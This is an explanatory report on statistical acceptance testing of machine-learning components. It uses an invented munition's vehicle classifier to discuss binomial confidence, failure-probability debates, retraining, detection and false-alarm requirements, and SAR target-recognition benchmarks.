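# Demonstrating Low Failure Rates in Machine-Learning Components: Acceptance Tests, Their Statistics and Their Limits

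## What a reliability demonstration tries to show

A reliability demonstration is a test by which a buyer decides whether to accept a product that must rarely fail. The buyer sets a limit on the failure rate and a level of confidence. Before testing starts, the buyer and supplier agree on the number of trials and how many failures the buyer will tolerate, and the product then either passes or fails. The method is older than machine learning and applies in the same form to a fuze, a relay or a machine-learning component, which is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

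Some form of sampling is hard to avoid when testing learned components. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. An engineer therefore cannot determine a failure rate from the design alone. The department also considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. For the same reasons, it warns that results from particular tests are hard to generalize, which is a difficulty for demonstrations too.

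### The running example and its terms

The rest of this report uses the example of a vehicle classifier in an invented air-launched munition. As the munition flies over an area, its sensor detects vehicles and the classifier assigns each one to a class. The buyer requires that the classifier misidentify a civilian vehicle as an enemy launcher on at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, and wants the supplier to show this at 90% confidence. Components of this type are real. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects, whose tasks included automatically identifying battlefield targets (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Officials on six of the ten projects told GAO that their teams had identified risks in operational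 use.

A trial, or demand, is one occasion on which the component must give an answer that someone can score right or wrong. Here, a trial is one encounter with a civilian vehicle, however many video frames the sensor records. A failure is a wrong answer of the kind that the requirement limits, which here means declaring that vehicle a launcher. The failure probability is the chance of a failure on a trial that testers draw at random from a stated distribution of uses. In this example, the distribution specifies how often each type of vehicle appears, such as a delivery van or fuel truck, and in what weather and from what angles. Trials are independent and identically distributed when they all come from one fixed distribution and none affects another's outcome.

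### The binomial model

Under those conditions the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Write p for the failure probability and n for the number of trials. One particular sequence with k failures and n − k correct answers has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Independence is what allows the multiplication, and identical distribution keeps p the same in every factor. The failures can fall in C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) different places in the sequence, so:

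P(exactly k failures in n trials) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For a run with no failures this shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ.

A run of 1,000 trials without a failure is weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier meets the limit. A classifier exactly at the limit, with p = 0.001, has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 trials, a 37% chance of making one, and a 26% chance of making two or more. A classifier with three times that failure rate still has about a 5% chance of making none.

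The evidence is even weaker if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of 50 trucks, each filmed 20 times, and the classifier always gives the same verdict on a given truck. The testers then have only 50 independent trials, and a classifier whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have a 95% chance of passing them all, instead of 37%. The failure count alone would not show that the trials were dependent.

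### Showing and estimating

Estimating a failure rate gives a best guess with a margin of error. A demonstration addresses a narrower question, which is whether the rate is below a set limit. The buyer presumes that the rate may be at or above the limit, and the supplier has to produce a result that would be unlikely if it were.

An estimated failure rate can meet a requirement without showing that the true rate does. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a supplier's classifier fails once in 1,000 trials. The best estimate is then 1 in 1,000, which meets the requirement. But a classifier exactly at the limit would do that well or better 74% of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate would do so 41% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the requirement is met. If the classifier never fails in the trials, the best estimate is zero. The usual textbook margin of error,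 which relies on the bell curve, is then also zero, which falsely implies certainty.

The confidence level measures how unlikely a pass would be. Let p₀ be the limit and c the largest number of failures with which a component still passes. Then:

Confidence level = 1 − [P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(c failures)], with every term worked out at p = p₀

The confidence is one minus the chance that a component exactly at the limit would pass. A component with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass. If the buyer allows no failures, the confidence is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ, where p₀ is the failure-rate limit and n is the number of trials. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, 1,000 trials without a failure give 63% confidence, and 90% confidence takes about 2,300.

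The confidence level is a property of the rule for passing, so the buyer and supplier can compute it before the first trial. A supplier who chooses the stopping point or the limit after looking at the data cannot claim that confidence level. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing, likewise includes "a predetermined level of confidence" in its definition of scientific rigor.

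### Why 90% confidence is not a 90% chance

A pass at 90% confidence means that a classifier that did not meet the requirement would have had at most a 10% chance of passing. This is different from a 90% chance that the classifier meets the requirement. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) gives the correct formula but wrongly describes confidence as "the probability that the actual reliability is at least r", where reliability is one minus the failure probability.

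Suppose that 100 suppliers each submit a classifier to a test of 2,302 trials with no failures allowed, which gives 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit of 1 in 1,000. Ninety of the classifiers are just over the limit, and each has an almost 10% chance of passing. The other ten fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and each has a 79% chance of passing. About nine of the ninety and eight of the ten pass, so buyers accept about 17 classifiers, and fewer than half of those meet the requirement. If instead ninety classifiers were good and ten were just over the limit, about 71 good ones and one bad one would pass, and an accepted classifier would have a nearly 99% chance of meeting the requirement.

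The test is the same in both cases, and so is the confidence level. What changed is the stock of classifiers that came to the test, and the test results of a single supplier contain no information about that. To get from a pass to a chance that this classifier is good, the buyer must add a belief held before the test. (Joshi's description comes out nearly right for a buyer who at the outset thought every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, which would be a strange opinion of a weapon that someone has spent years developing.)

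The test does give the buyer a guarantee about the procedure. In the long run, no more than about 10% of components with failure rates at or above the limit will pass if each is tested once. This guarantee is useful because it holds whatever the buyer believes about the supplier, but retesting can easily undermine it. If a classifier's failure rate is at the limit, and the supplier responds to each failed test by making changes that do not improve it and retesting with fresh trials, the chance of at least one pass in seven attempts is 52%.

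### Benchmark scores and fault-finding

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed collection of test cases. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset". Such a figure is useful for comparing two classifiers, but it supports a claim about encounters in use only if the test cases were drawn at random from those encounters. It also comes with no failure limit and no stated chance of a wrong pass, and it can hide the one error the buyer cares about. A classifier that calls every civilian truck a launcher will still score 99% on 10,000 images if only 100 of them show civilian trucks and it gets the rest right.

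Demand for scores of this kind is growing. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, for a system to assess new models against "mission-specific benchmarks" as developers release them, with guidance on what counts as a good score. Such a system would help an office choose quickly among many models. The munition's buyer could use its scores as a demonstration only if the test cases were a random sample of thousands of the munition's likely encounters.

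In testing to find and fix faults, the tester picks the hardest cases and reports each failure to the developers, who change the component. This improves the classifier, and a tester who finds ten failures in a day has done good work. But those ten failures are little help in estimating the failure probability, because the tester did not draw the cases at random from expected use and because retraining replaces the classifier that failed.

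A demonstration applies to one frozen set of trained parameters, because retraining can produce a different model. Under the manual, developers may repeat the training phase until the model reaches the required metrics, and testers must allow for the possibility that the same training data will yield different models on different runs. Under the manual, testers also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on other hardware, which matters for a munition with a small processor, because the compressed version is strictly speaking a new component. The trials must also be new to the developers, so the Department of Defense uses an independent test dataset that shares no instance with the training, validation and test datasets and that testers keep from the developers.

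### Who tests a weapon, and when

In the United States the supplier tests first, on its own components and prototypes. Government developmental testers work alongside and after it. They help engineers with the design and check whether the system meets its technical specifications and the contract, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), sets out. Operational testers come last. Each service has an independent agency for this that reports directly to the service chief, and it tests production-representative weapons with trained operators in realistic combat conditions, for major programmes before the decision on full-rate production. The supplier's employees may take part only so far as they would help run or maintain the system in real missions. In the traditional sequence, a system that fails operational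 testing goes back to developmental testing. A demonstration of the 1-in-1,000 limit could sit in either government stage. Developmental testers are more likely to have room for thousands of trials, and operational testers have the independence and the realistic conditions. (The Pentagon also runs "operational demonstrations" of rapidly acquired systems, which are field events and need not involve any statistical claim.)

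The National Academies committee thinks that this sequence, which served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years, fails for AI because deployed models need continuous monitoring and retraining as conditions change. The committee is probably right that two separate phases are too slow, but the statistical problem remains. If the supplier retrains the classifier every month, the buyer has a new component every month, and last month's trials count as evidence about the new version only if there is a further argument that the two versions behave alike.

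The Pentagon's testing arrangements are changing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office overseeing operational testing had 265 programmes on its list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, and that its authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then rose to 45 by January 2026. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a board the Pentagon created in 2026 can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The department also told GAO that it planned to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026, so the rules of December 2024 may soon change.

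### The evidence a supplier might offer

Those rules do not tie evaluators to a single kind of test. The Department of Defense instruction calls for efficient use of data from supplier, developmental, operational and live-fire tests together with results from models, and it recommends Bayesian or similar methods for sequential testing. A supplier trying to show that the classifier meets its limit might bring any of the following:

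- Random trials are encounters that testers draw from the expected conditions of use and score with the binomial model.
- In a sequential test, the testers keep a running tally and stop as soon as it favours acceptance or rejection strongly enough.
- Live firings put the whole weapon, classifier included, against real or surrogate targets, though usually only a few times.
- Bayesian methods let an analyst combine development records with operational results, starting from a stated prior belief.
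- Simulation supplies artificial encounters in large numbers, and an analyst can concentrate them on the conditions where failures are likely and then correct for having done so.
- In an adversarial test, a team playing the enemy tries to cause misidentifications on purpose, for instance with decoys or paint.
- The record of systems already in use consists of real encounters, to the extent that anyone found out afterwards what the vehicle was.
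- An argument from design gives reasons why a failure could happen only if several independent safeguards broke down together.

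## Whether a fixed program has a failure probability

Most of the evidence on that list is statistical and assumes that the classifier has a failure probability that tests can measure. Some software engineers deny that it has one. Once developers freeze a network's trained parameters, or weights, the network gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong about a given image. On this view, a trained network is like a multiplication table with a few misprints, whose entry for 7 × 8 is either right or wrong and has no probability of failure.

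### The objection

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the reliability of a software component is either 1 or 0. Mechanical parts corrode, fatigue and vary in manufacture, and engineers know from long experience how often each mechanism breaks a part. Software, they argue, has no such mechanisms. Their paper appeared in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, an association of safety engineers.

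They mainly criticize the binomial model, which requires the same failure probability on every trial. They imagine a program whose counter overflows, so it works 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. An engineer who judged either program by its failure-free record would be most confident in it just before it failed.

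Civil aviation practice fits this view. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how aircraft engineers set quantitative safety objectives, which are upper limits on the average probability of a harmful event. Engineers divide each objective among a system's hardware components. They assign software a development assurance level instead, which determines how rigorously developers must work. Meeting the assurance objectives for a level does not give the software a failure rate. DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software, has 71 such objectives for the most critical level and 26 for Level D, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

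### Where the randomness comes from

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the standard reply, which predates Daniels and Tudor's paper. Engineers call software failures "systematic", but Littlewood argues that this word describes only how a fault causes a failure. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, so users still can't be certain when the program will fail. Even if the munition's classifier misidentifies every crane truck, it is still a matter of chance whether the next vehicle is one.

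Ladkin (2017), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, makes the point with an urn. The urn holds one ball for each past run of a program, marked with the input and coloured white if the program handled it correctly or black if it did not. The balls never change colour, but if someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it and stirs the urn, the chance of drawing black each time equals the share of black balls.

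In symbols, let Pr(x) be the probability that input x occurs, and let e(x) be 1 if the network errs on x and 0 if it does not. Then:

Failure probability = sum over all inputs x of e(x) × Pr(x)

The failure probability is the share of the input distribution on which the network errs. The function e is deterministic and depends only on the network and the correct answers, while Pr(x) depends on where and how people use the network. A network has no failure probability until someone specifies both e and Pr(x).

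Suppose that the munition's classifier makes only two kinds of mistake. It always identifies a crane truck as a launcher when the boom is lowered, and a fuel tanker as a launcher when the sun is low. The table gives its failure probability in two invented places.

| Civilian vehicle | Classifier's answer | Share of encounters in a farming district | Share of encounters at a container port |
|---|---|---|---|
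| Crane truck, boom lowered | Launcher (wrong) | 0.0002 | 0.0040 |
| Fuel tanker in low sun | Launcher (wrong) | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
| All others | Civilian (right) | 0.9995 | 0.9950 |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.0005** | **0.0050** |

The same network is twice as good as the 1-in-1,000 limit requires in the farming district and five times worse than the limit at the port. It would have a 32% chance of getting through 2,302 trials without a failure if testers drew them from the district, and about a 1-in-100,000 chance if they drew them from the port. A requirement that gives a failure rate without naming a distribution is therefore incomplete. (Whether anyone can know the distribution for a future war is a separate and harder problem.)

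### What remains of the objection

Daniels and Tudor's examples do not refute this account. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, points out that they never define a trial. If the memory is reset before every trial, the counter cannot build up across trials. In the leap-year case, the date is an input, and testers who have never sampled a leap day can conclude nothing about leap days. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this "a textbook mistake" in sampling and do not see it as a reason to abandon statistics.

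Daniels and Tudor concede that the model may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory between runs. Many image classifiers also keep no memory between runs. Pai's example is a feedforward network, whose output depends only on the current input. The counter problem could still arise in the software around such a network, for instance in a tracker that carries information from one video frame to the next. Testers can deal with that by treating each whole encounter as one trial and resetting the software before it, provided the munition also resets it in flight.

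The objection is stronger as a warning about practice. Ladkin agrees that engineers cannot take a number of trials from a table in a standard without checking that the model fits their software. Both sides also agree that no feasible amount of testing before use can demonstrate the failure rates that aviation wants for its most critical functions, around one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood quotes the 1992 version of the aviation standard, which omits software failure rates for a similar reason, that the available methods did not give results that people could trust "to the level required". This reason concerns extremely low failure rates and has much less force against a limit of 1 in 1,000.

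Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a requirement of about that size. Its operators originally wanted the software in the main protection system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, which a review of the wider plant found to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini add that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

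Daniels and Tudor prefer rigorous development, and they cite nearly 30 years in which nobody attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed under the aviation standard failing to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one. Daniels and Tudor's argument is also hard to extend to a learned classifier, because much of aviation assurance consists of tracing code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for millions of weights.

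### Other sources of variation

Because of sensor noise, two passes over the same parked truck produce slightly different images, and the classifier may get one right and the other wrong. The noise enters before the image reaches the network, so it belongs in the input distribution and the formula still holds. If the program itself contains a random step, e(x) can be any probability from 0 to 1, not just 0 or 1.

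Training is random in a different way. A random seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, so runs with different seeds can produce different networks. An average failure rate over many seeds describes the supplier's training process, but the buyer receives one network, which may be better or worse than that average.

Ambiguous ground truth affects the scoring. Ladkin's 2017 chapter stresses that the binomial mathematics assumes testers detect every failure correctly. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and scorers wrongly mark 1 in 500 correct answers as failures, perhaps because they cannot tell whether a truck was civilian. A perfect classifier would then appear to fail at twice the permitted rate. If scorers overlook half of all failures, a classifier that fails at twice the permitted rate would appear to meet it.

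For a stated distribution, the classifier's failure probability is a fixed but unknown number. Further trials reduce the assessor's uncertainty about it but do not change it. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) similarly distinguishes a property of a population of programs from an assessor's confidence in one particular program. It concerns the probability that a program will never fail in its operating environment.

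### The probability of having no faults

That chance is the main rival to the failure probability. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, observe that people who approve life-critical software tend to think in these terms. They see an extra check as raising the chance that the program has no dangerous faults, and seldom as lowering a failure rate. The two quantities fit into one formula. Let q be the probability that the program is free of faults, and p its failure probability if it is not. Then:

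P(no failure in n trials) = q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n, which matters for products with very long service lives. Bertolino and Strigini consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights in its lifetime. If a critical system fails once in 10 million flights, there is a 30% chance of at least one failure in that lifetime. Demonstrating even that rate at 90% confidence would take about 23 million flights without a failure. An assessor who could justify 99% confidence that the system has no relevant faults could claim at least a 99% chance of no failures, however many flights there were. Rushby and colleagues think this reasoning explains how aviation certification works, though their paper only proposes experiments to check it.

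It is difficult to justify a value for q. Bertolino and Strigini find a value above 90% plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, after much checking. Such a value is harder to justify for larger programs. Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) put the best defect rates he knew of at about one per 25,000 lines of code, and at that rate the 100,000 lines of Sizewell B's main protection software would contain about four defects. A high q also gives no information about how bad the program is if it does have a fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

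For the munition's classifier, q is zero once anyone sees it misidentify a vehicle within its intended use. The formula then reduces to the binomial one, and only p is left to argue about. The buyer accepted that the classifier would make some errors by setting a limit of 1 in 1,000, which allows about ten misidentifications in 10,000 encounters. Fault-freeness might still be a sensible claim for a small piece of code next to the classifier, such as one that blocks an attack outside a permitted area.

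### Why retraining starts the argument again

Suppose the developers retrain the classifier on pictures of crane trucks and it stops misidentifying them. Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for every image, so the new version may now misidentify horse trailers that the old one got right. Trials of the old version put no upper bound on how often the new version makes such errors. Littlewood makes the same point about ordinary bug fixes, and considers it safest to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free trials since the last change.

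A trend of steady improvement across versions, which a supplier might cite instead, gives little evidence of whether the latest change made the system less reliable. Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

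Testers can reuse some of the evidence from the old version. Whenever the new version errs, either the old version also errs or the two disagree. The new failure probability therefore cannot exceed the old one plus the rate of disagreement, with both measured under the same distribution. Testers can estimate disagreement from recorded encounters without knowing what the vehicles were. If the old version fails on 0.0005 of encounters and the two disagree on 0.0001, the new version fails on at most 0.0006. But if retraining changes one answer in a hundred, the bound is above 0.01, which is too high to be useful here.

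### A proposal for learned components in aircraft

Pai proposes giving learned components in aircraft a quantitative safety objective as well as a development assurance level. Engineers use fault trees to calculate the probability of a system failure from the failures of its parts, but these trees currently include numerical rates only for hardware. Pai would add rates for wrong answers from a learned component, using the definition of failure probability above. He expects regulators to require something like this, though standards committees were still working on guidance when he wrote.

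Pai's example is a network that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. Under the safety analysis, the system may miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. If misses were independent across images and the network missed the sign in 10% of images, the binomial formula would give about a 1-in-20,000 chance of seven or more misses, which is well within the limit. Pai therefore requires the network's miss rate to be at most 10% per image.

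The calculation assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data, no other objects that resemble the sign, and a stable input distribution. It leaves false alarms for later work. The weakest assumption is independence, because the images show the same sign moments apart. Pai concedes this, but argues that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. Correlation makes the per-image figure much less useful than it appears. A network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects the rest perfectly meets the 10% requirement, but its failure rate is 500 times what the safety objective allows. To demonstrate the objective at 90% confidence, engineers would still have to test about 11,500 independent, whole approaches to signs without a miss.

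Even that is feasible only because the objective is modest. In Pai's example, a missed warning counts as a minor failure because pilots are still watching for the signs themselves. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, the same method would produce an objective far too strict to verify by testing.

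## Writing detection, false-alarm and misidentification requirements that a test can decide

In Pai's example, a network could meet its limit on missed images and still miss whole signs at 500 times the acceptable rate, because the requirement was set per image while the danger had to be measured per taxi operation. Requirements for learned components often have faults like this. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, which makes good testing nearly impossible.

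### Why "95% accurate" fails as a requirement

Suppose the munition's buyer had asked for a classifier that is "95% accurate". The supplier could count video frames or whole vehicles, and could run the test in clear weather at close range. With no confidence level stated, the supplier might claim a pass after getting 95 of 100 vehicles right. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so missing a launcher counts the same as declaring a bus to be a launcher.

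Requirements that compare a component with people are no easier to test. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the example "detects targets as well as humans", which leaves open whether the standard is the best human or the average one, and whether it concerns peak or average performance. A buyer who wants human-level performance could first measure the error rate of trained crews on the same encounters, then write that rate into the requirement.

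A requirement can also be too detailed. In an example from the autonomous-systems guidebook, engineers want a robot arm to avoid obstacles, so they list the objects it must not touch, but the list cannot include everything that might enter the workspace. A list of civilian vehicle types has the same gap unless it includes a category for any other civilian vehicle.

A test can decide whether a requirement is met once the buyer has specified what counts as a failure, the denominator (what counts as one opportunity for failure), the conditions, the limit, the confidence level and the rule for scoring doubtful cases. The munition's buyer has so far specified only the limit, 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the confidence level, 90%.

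### Events and their denominators

The munition's software performs automatic target recognition, which means it finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target or non-target classes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys work on this task with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes detailed images through cloud and darkness. The survey divides the task into two stages. Detection finds the places in a large image where a target may be, and classification identifies what is there, so the error rates for the two stages need different denominators.

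The probability of detection is the share of encountered launchers that the system labels as launchers. Some engineers count a detection as soon as the software flags an object, whatever class it then assigns, so the buyer has to specify which meaning applies.

A false alarm occurs when the system declares a target where there is no object of interest, for instance at a rock or a shed. Empty ground has no natural unit to count, so engineers state false alarms per frame, per hour or per square kilometre. Suppose the munition flies at 30 metres per second, sees a strip 500 metres wide and records 30 frames per second. One false alarm in 10,000 frames is then about 11 an hour, or 0.2 per square kilometre. At another speed or frame rate, the three figures would no longer be equivalent. The per-frame rate can also count the same object repeatedly, since a rock that stays in view for three seconds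 appears in 90 frames and can count as 90 false alarms.

Area is the best denominator for this munition's false-alarm rate, because the number of rocks and sheds it could mistake for targets depends on how much ground it searches. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per square kilometre, the chance of none in an area A is e^(−λA). At 0.2 per square kilometre, a search of 5 square kilometres has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms.

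A misidentification is a real object assigned to the wrong class. Its rate belongs to an ordered pair of classes:

Misidentification rate from class i to class j = (class-i vehicles declared to be class j) ÷ (all class-i vehicles encountered)

The order matters because mistaking a truck for a launcher may lead to civilian deaths, while mistaking a launcher for a truck lets a target escape. The buyer's 1-in-1,000 limit covers only the first error.

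### The confusion matrix and the base rate

A confusion matrix counts the objects in each combination of actual and declared class. The one below shows the average result for 1,000 objects, 10 of them targets, when the system detects 95% of targets and declares 1% of non-targets to be targets.

| Actual object | Declared target | Declared non-target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
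| Non-target | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |
| **Total** | **19.4** | **980.6** | **1,000** |

Detection and misidentification rates are calculated from the rows. The column of declared targets shows how far an operator can trust a declaration, and here 9.9 of 19.4 declarations, or 51%, are wrong. Wrong declarations outnumber correct ones because non-targets are 99 times as common as targets. Accuracy does not reflect this problem, since it is 98.96%, slightly below the 99% that a program would score by never declaring a target.

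The share of targets among all objects is the base rate. If s is the base rate, D the probability of detection and F the rate at which the system declares non-targets to be targets, then:

Share of declarations that are wrong = (1 − s)F ÷ [sD + (1 − s)F]

A supplier who tested the same system on equal numbers of targets and non-targets would find that only 1% of declarations were wrong. A requirement should therefore limit D and F, which do not depend on the proportion of targets as long as the mix within each class stays the same. A limit on precision, the share of declarations that are correct, makes sense only with a stated base rate.

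Choosing the limit still requires knowing the base rate and the number of vehicles the munition will pass. With the munition's 1-in-1,000 limit and 95% detection, about 9% of declarations would be wrong if 1 vehicle in 100 were a launcher, and 91% if 1 in 10,000 were. A munition that misidentifies 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles and passes 50 of them in one search has about a 5% chance of misidentifying at least one, if the errors are independent.

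### Trading detection against misidentification

Many classifiers give each vehicle a score and declare it a launcher when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more launchers but also misidentifies more trucks as launchers. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots D against F as the threshold changes. The next table gives three points from an invented curve, again with 10 targets among 1,000 objects.

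| Threshold | Detection probability (D) | Non-targets declared targets (F) | Declarations that are wrong | Total errors per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 83% | 49.7 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 51% | 10.4 |
| High | 85% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.5 |

The high threshold makes a quarter as many errors as the middle one, even though the middle one is close to the "knee" of the curve, where D − F is largest. If a missed target carries a loss of M and a wrong declaration a loss of W, the average loss per object is s(1 − D)M + (1 − s)FW. On a smooth curve, this loss is lowest where the slope of D against F equals (1 − s)W ÷ sM. If M = W and 1 object in 100 is a target, that slope is 99, whereas the slope at the knee is 1. If hitting a civilian vehicle is worse than missing a launcher, the best slope is steeper and the best threshold higher.

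The Department of Defense gives a hypothetical example of a contract that rewards detection alone. A chemical-agent detector takes periodic air samples, and a learned model analyses them. If the contractor's incentive is to detect as many attacks as possible, training will penalize missed attacks heavily, and the model will tend to raise more false alarms, possibly so many that the detector is unusable on a real mission. Most likely, the detector will be used in a place that is never attacked. If it samples once a minute and gives a false alarm on 1% of clean samples, it will raise about 14 false alarms a day there.

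A combined score does not necessarily solve the problem. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and the probability of detection, treats the two as equally important. The department points out that commanders usually prefer one model to another even when their F1 scores are the same. It suggests that developers train several trial versions with different penalties for each type of error to map the available trade-offs, and it warns that the knee of the resulting curve may not suit the mission.

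### What "no decision" does to the figures

A classifier may also decline to answer when its score is near the threshold. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with civilian vehicles it declares 10 to be launchers, gives no decision on 990 and identifies the other 9,000 correctly. The misidentification rate is 1 in 1,000 if the denominator includes every encounter, and 1 in 901 if it includes only those with a decision. The choice of denominator determines whether the estimate meets the limit.

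The detection rate depends on whether it includes vehicles the classifier left undecided. If the classifier identifies 80 of 100 launchers correctly, gives no decision on 15 and calls 5 civilian, it has detected 80% of all launchers but 94% of those it decided on. The confusion matrix needs a "no decision" column so that its row totals include the undecided vehicles. A ROC curve that omits them shows performance only on the vehicles that were easiest to classify.

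The fairest rule for scoring an undecided result depends on what the system does next. If the munition never attacks without a decision, a launcher that the classifier can't identify counts as a missed target, but a truck that it can't identify does not count as a misidentification. If the image goes to an operator instead, the operator's mistakes are part of the system's failure rate, and a test of the classifier alone would not measure them.

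### Standard and extended operating conditions

All these rates depend on the operating conditions. The survey of SAR target recognition lists changes that a system should withstand, including a different pose, moved parts, image noise, objects that hide part of the target, and jamming. In evaluations of target recognition, the test images closely resemble the training images under standard operating conditions and differ from them in some stated way under extended operating conditions.

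The best-known example is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of airborne radar images from the 1990s that DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, released to the public. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes how researchers use it. Under standard conditions, they train a classifier on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Under extended conditions, the test angle is 30 or 45 degrees, the test vehicles are different versions of the training vehicles, or the researchers add noise.

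*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers now reach nearly 99% accuracy on the MSTAR dataset. It describes the dataset as outdated, though more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. The vehicles in MSTAR stand on grass in the centre of the image, and most of the public images come from one location. The background therefore correlates with the type of vehicle, so a classifier can score well partly by recognizing the ground.

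Even without that flaw, a 99% score on MSTAR would be of little use to the munition's buyer. It leaves an error rate of 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit. The set also shows military vehicles, so the buyer cannot use it to measure how often a classifier mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher. Liu and colleagues mention two earlier sets of civilian vehicles, one simulated and one measured, but both cover few vehicle types and few conditions.

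Their own set has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene, with viewing angles from 15 to 60 degrees. They tested 15 recognition methods in seven experimental settings and found that methods with good results on earlier sets performed poorly under the harder changes of angle and scene. The comparison covers research methods, so it does not show how a particular weapon's classifier would perform, but it is good evidence that success under standard conditions does not carry over to extended ones. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) is a newer benchmark for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its ratings are not failure rates, but are based on criteria that include how specific a model's design is to radar and how rigorously its developers compared it with other models.

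If the buyer writes only "in operational conditions" in a requirement, the supplier could test at 15 degrees on grass. The buyer has to list the angles, surroundings, weather and vehicle configurations that the test must cover, and state how often each occurs in the test.

### Separate limits for classes and conditions

A classifier can meet a single limit across the whole mix and still fail every time on a rare vehicle. If ambulances make up 1 in 2,000 encounters with civilian vehicles, misclassifying every ambulance as a launcher uses only half of the permitted failures, so the buyer may want a separate limit for each class of vehicle and each condition.

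Setting a separate limit for each combination of class and condition multiplies the number of trials. By the formula in the next section, demonstrating a 1-in-1,000 limit at 90% confidence takes 2,302 encounters without a failure, so five classes in four conditions, or 20 combinations, need 46,040. The supplier's risk also grows, because a classifier that fails 1 time in 10,000 in every combination, a tenth of the limit, has a 79% chance of passing one of these tests but only a 1% chance of passing all 20.

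Engineers often save trials by testing a few combinations of conditions and interpolating between them. The Department of Defense warns against relying on this for learned models. Standard experimental designs assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and they tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

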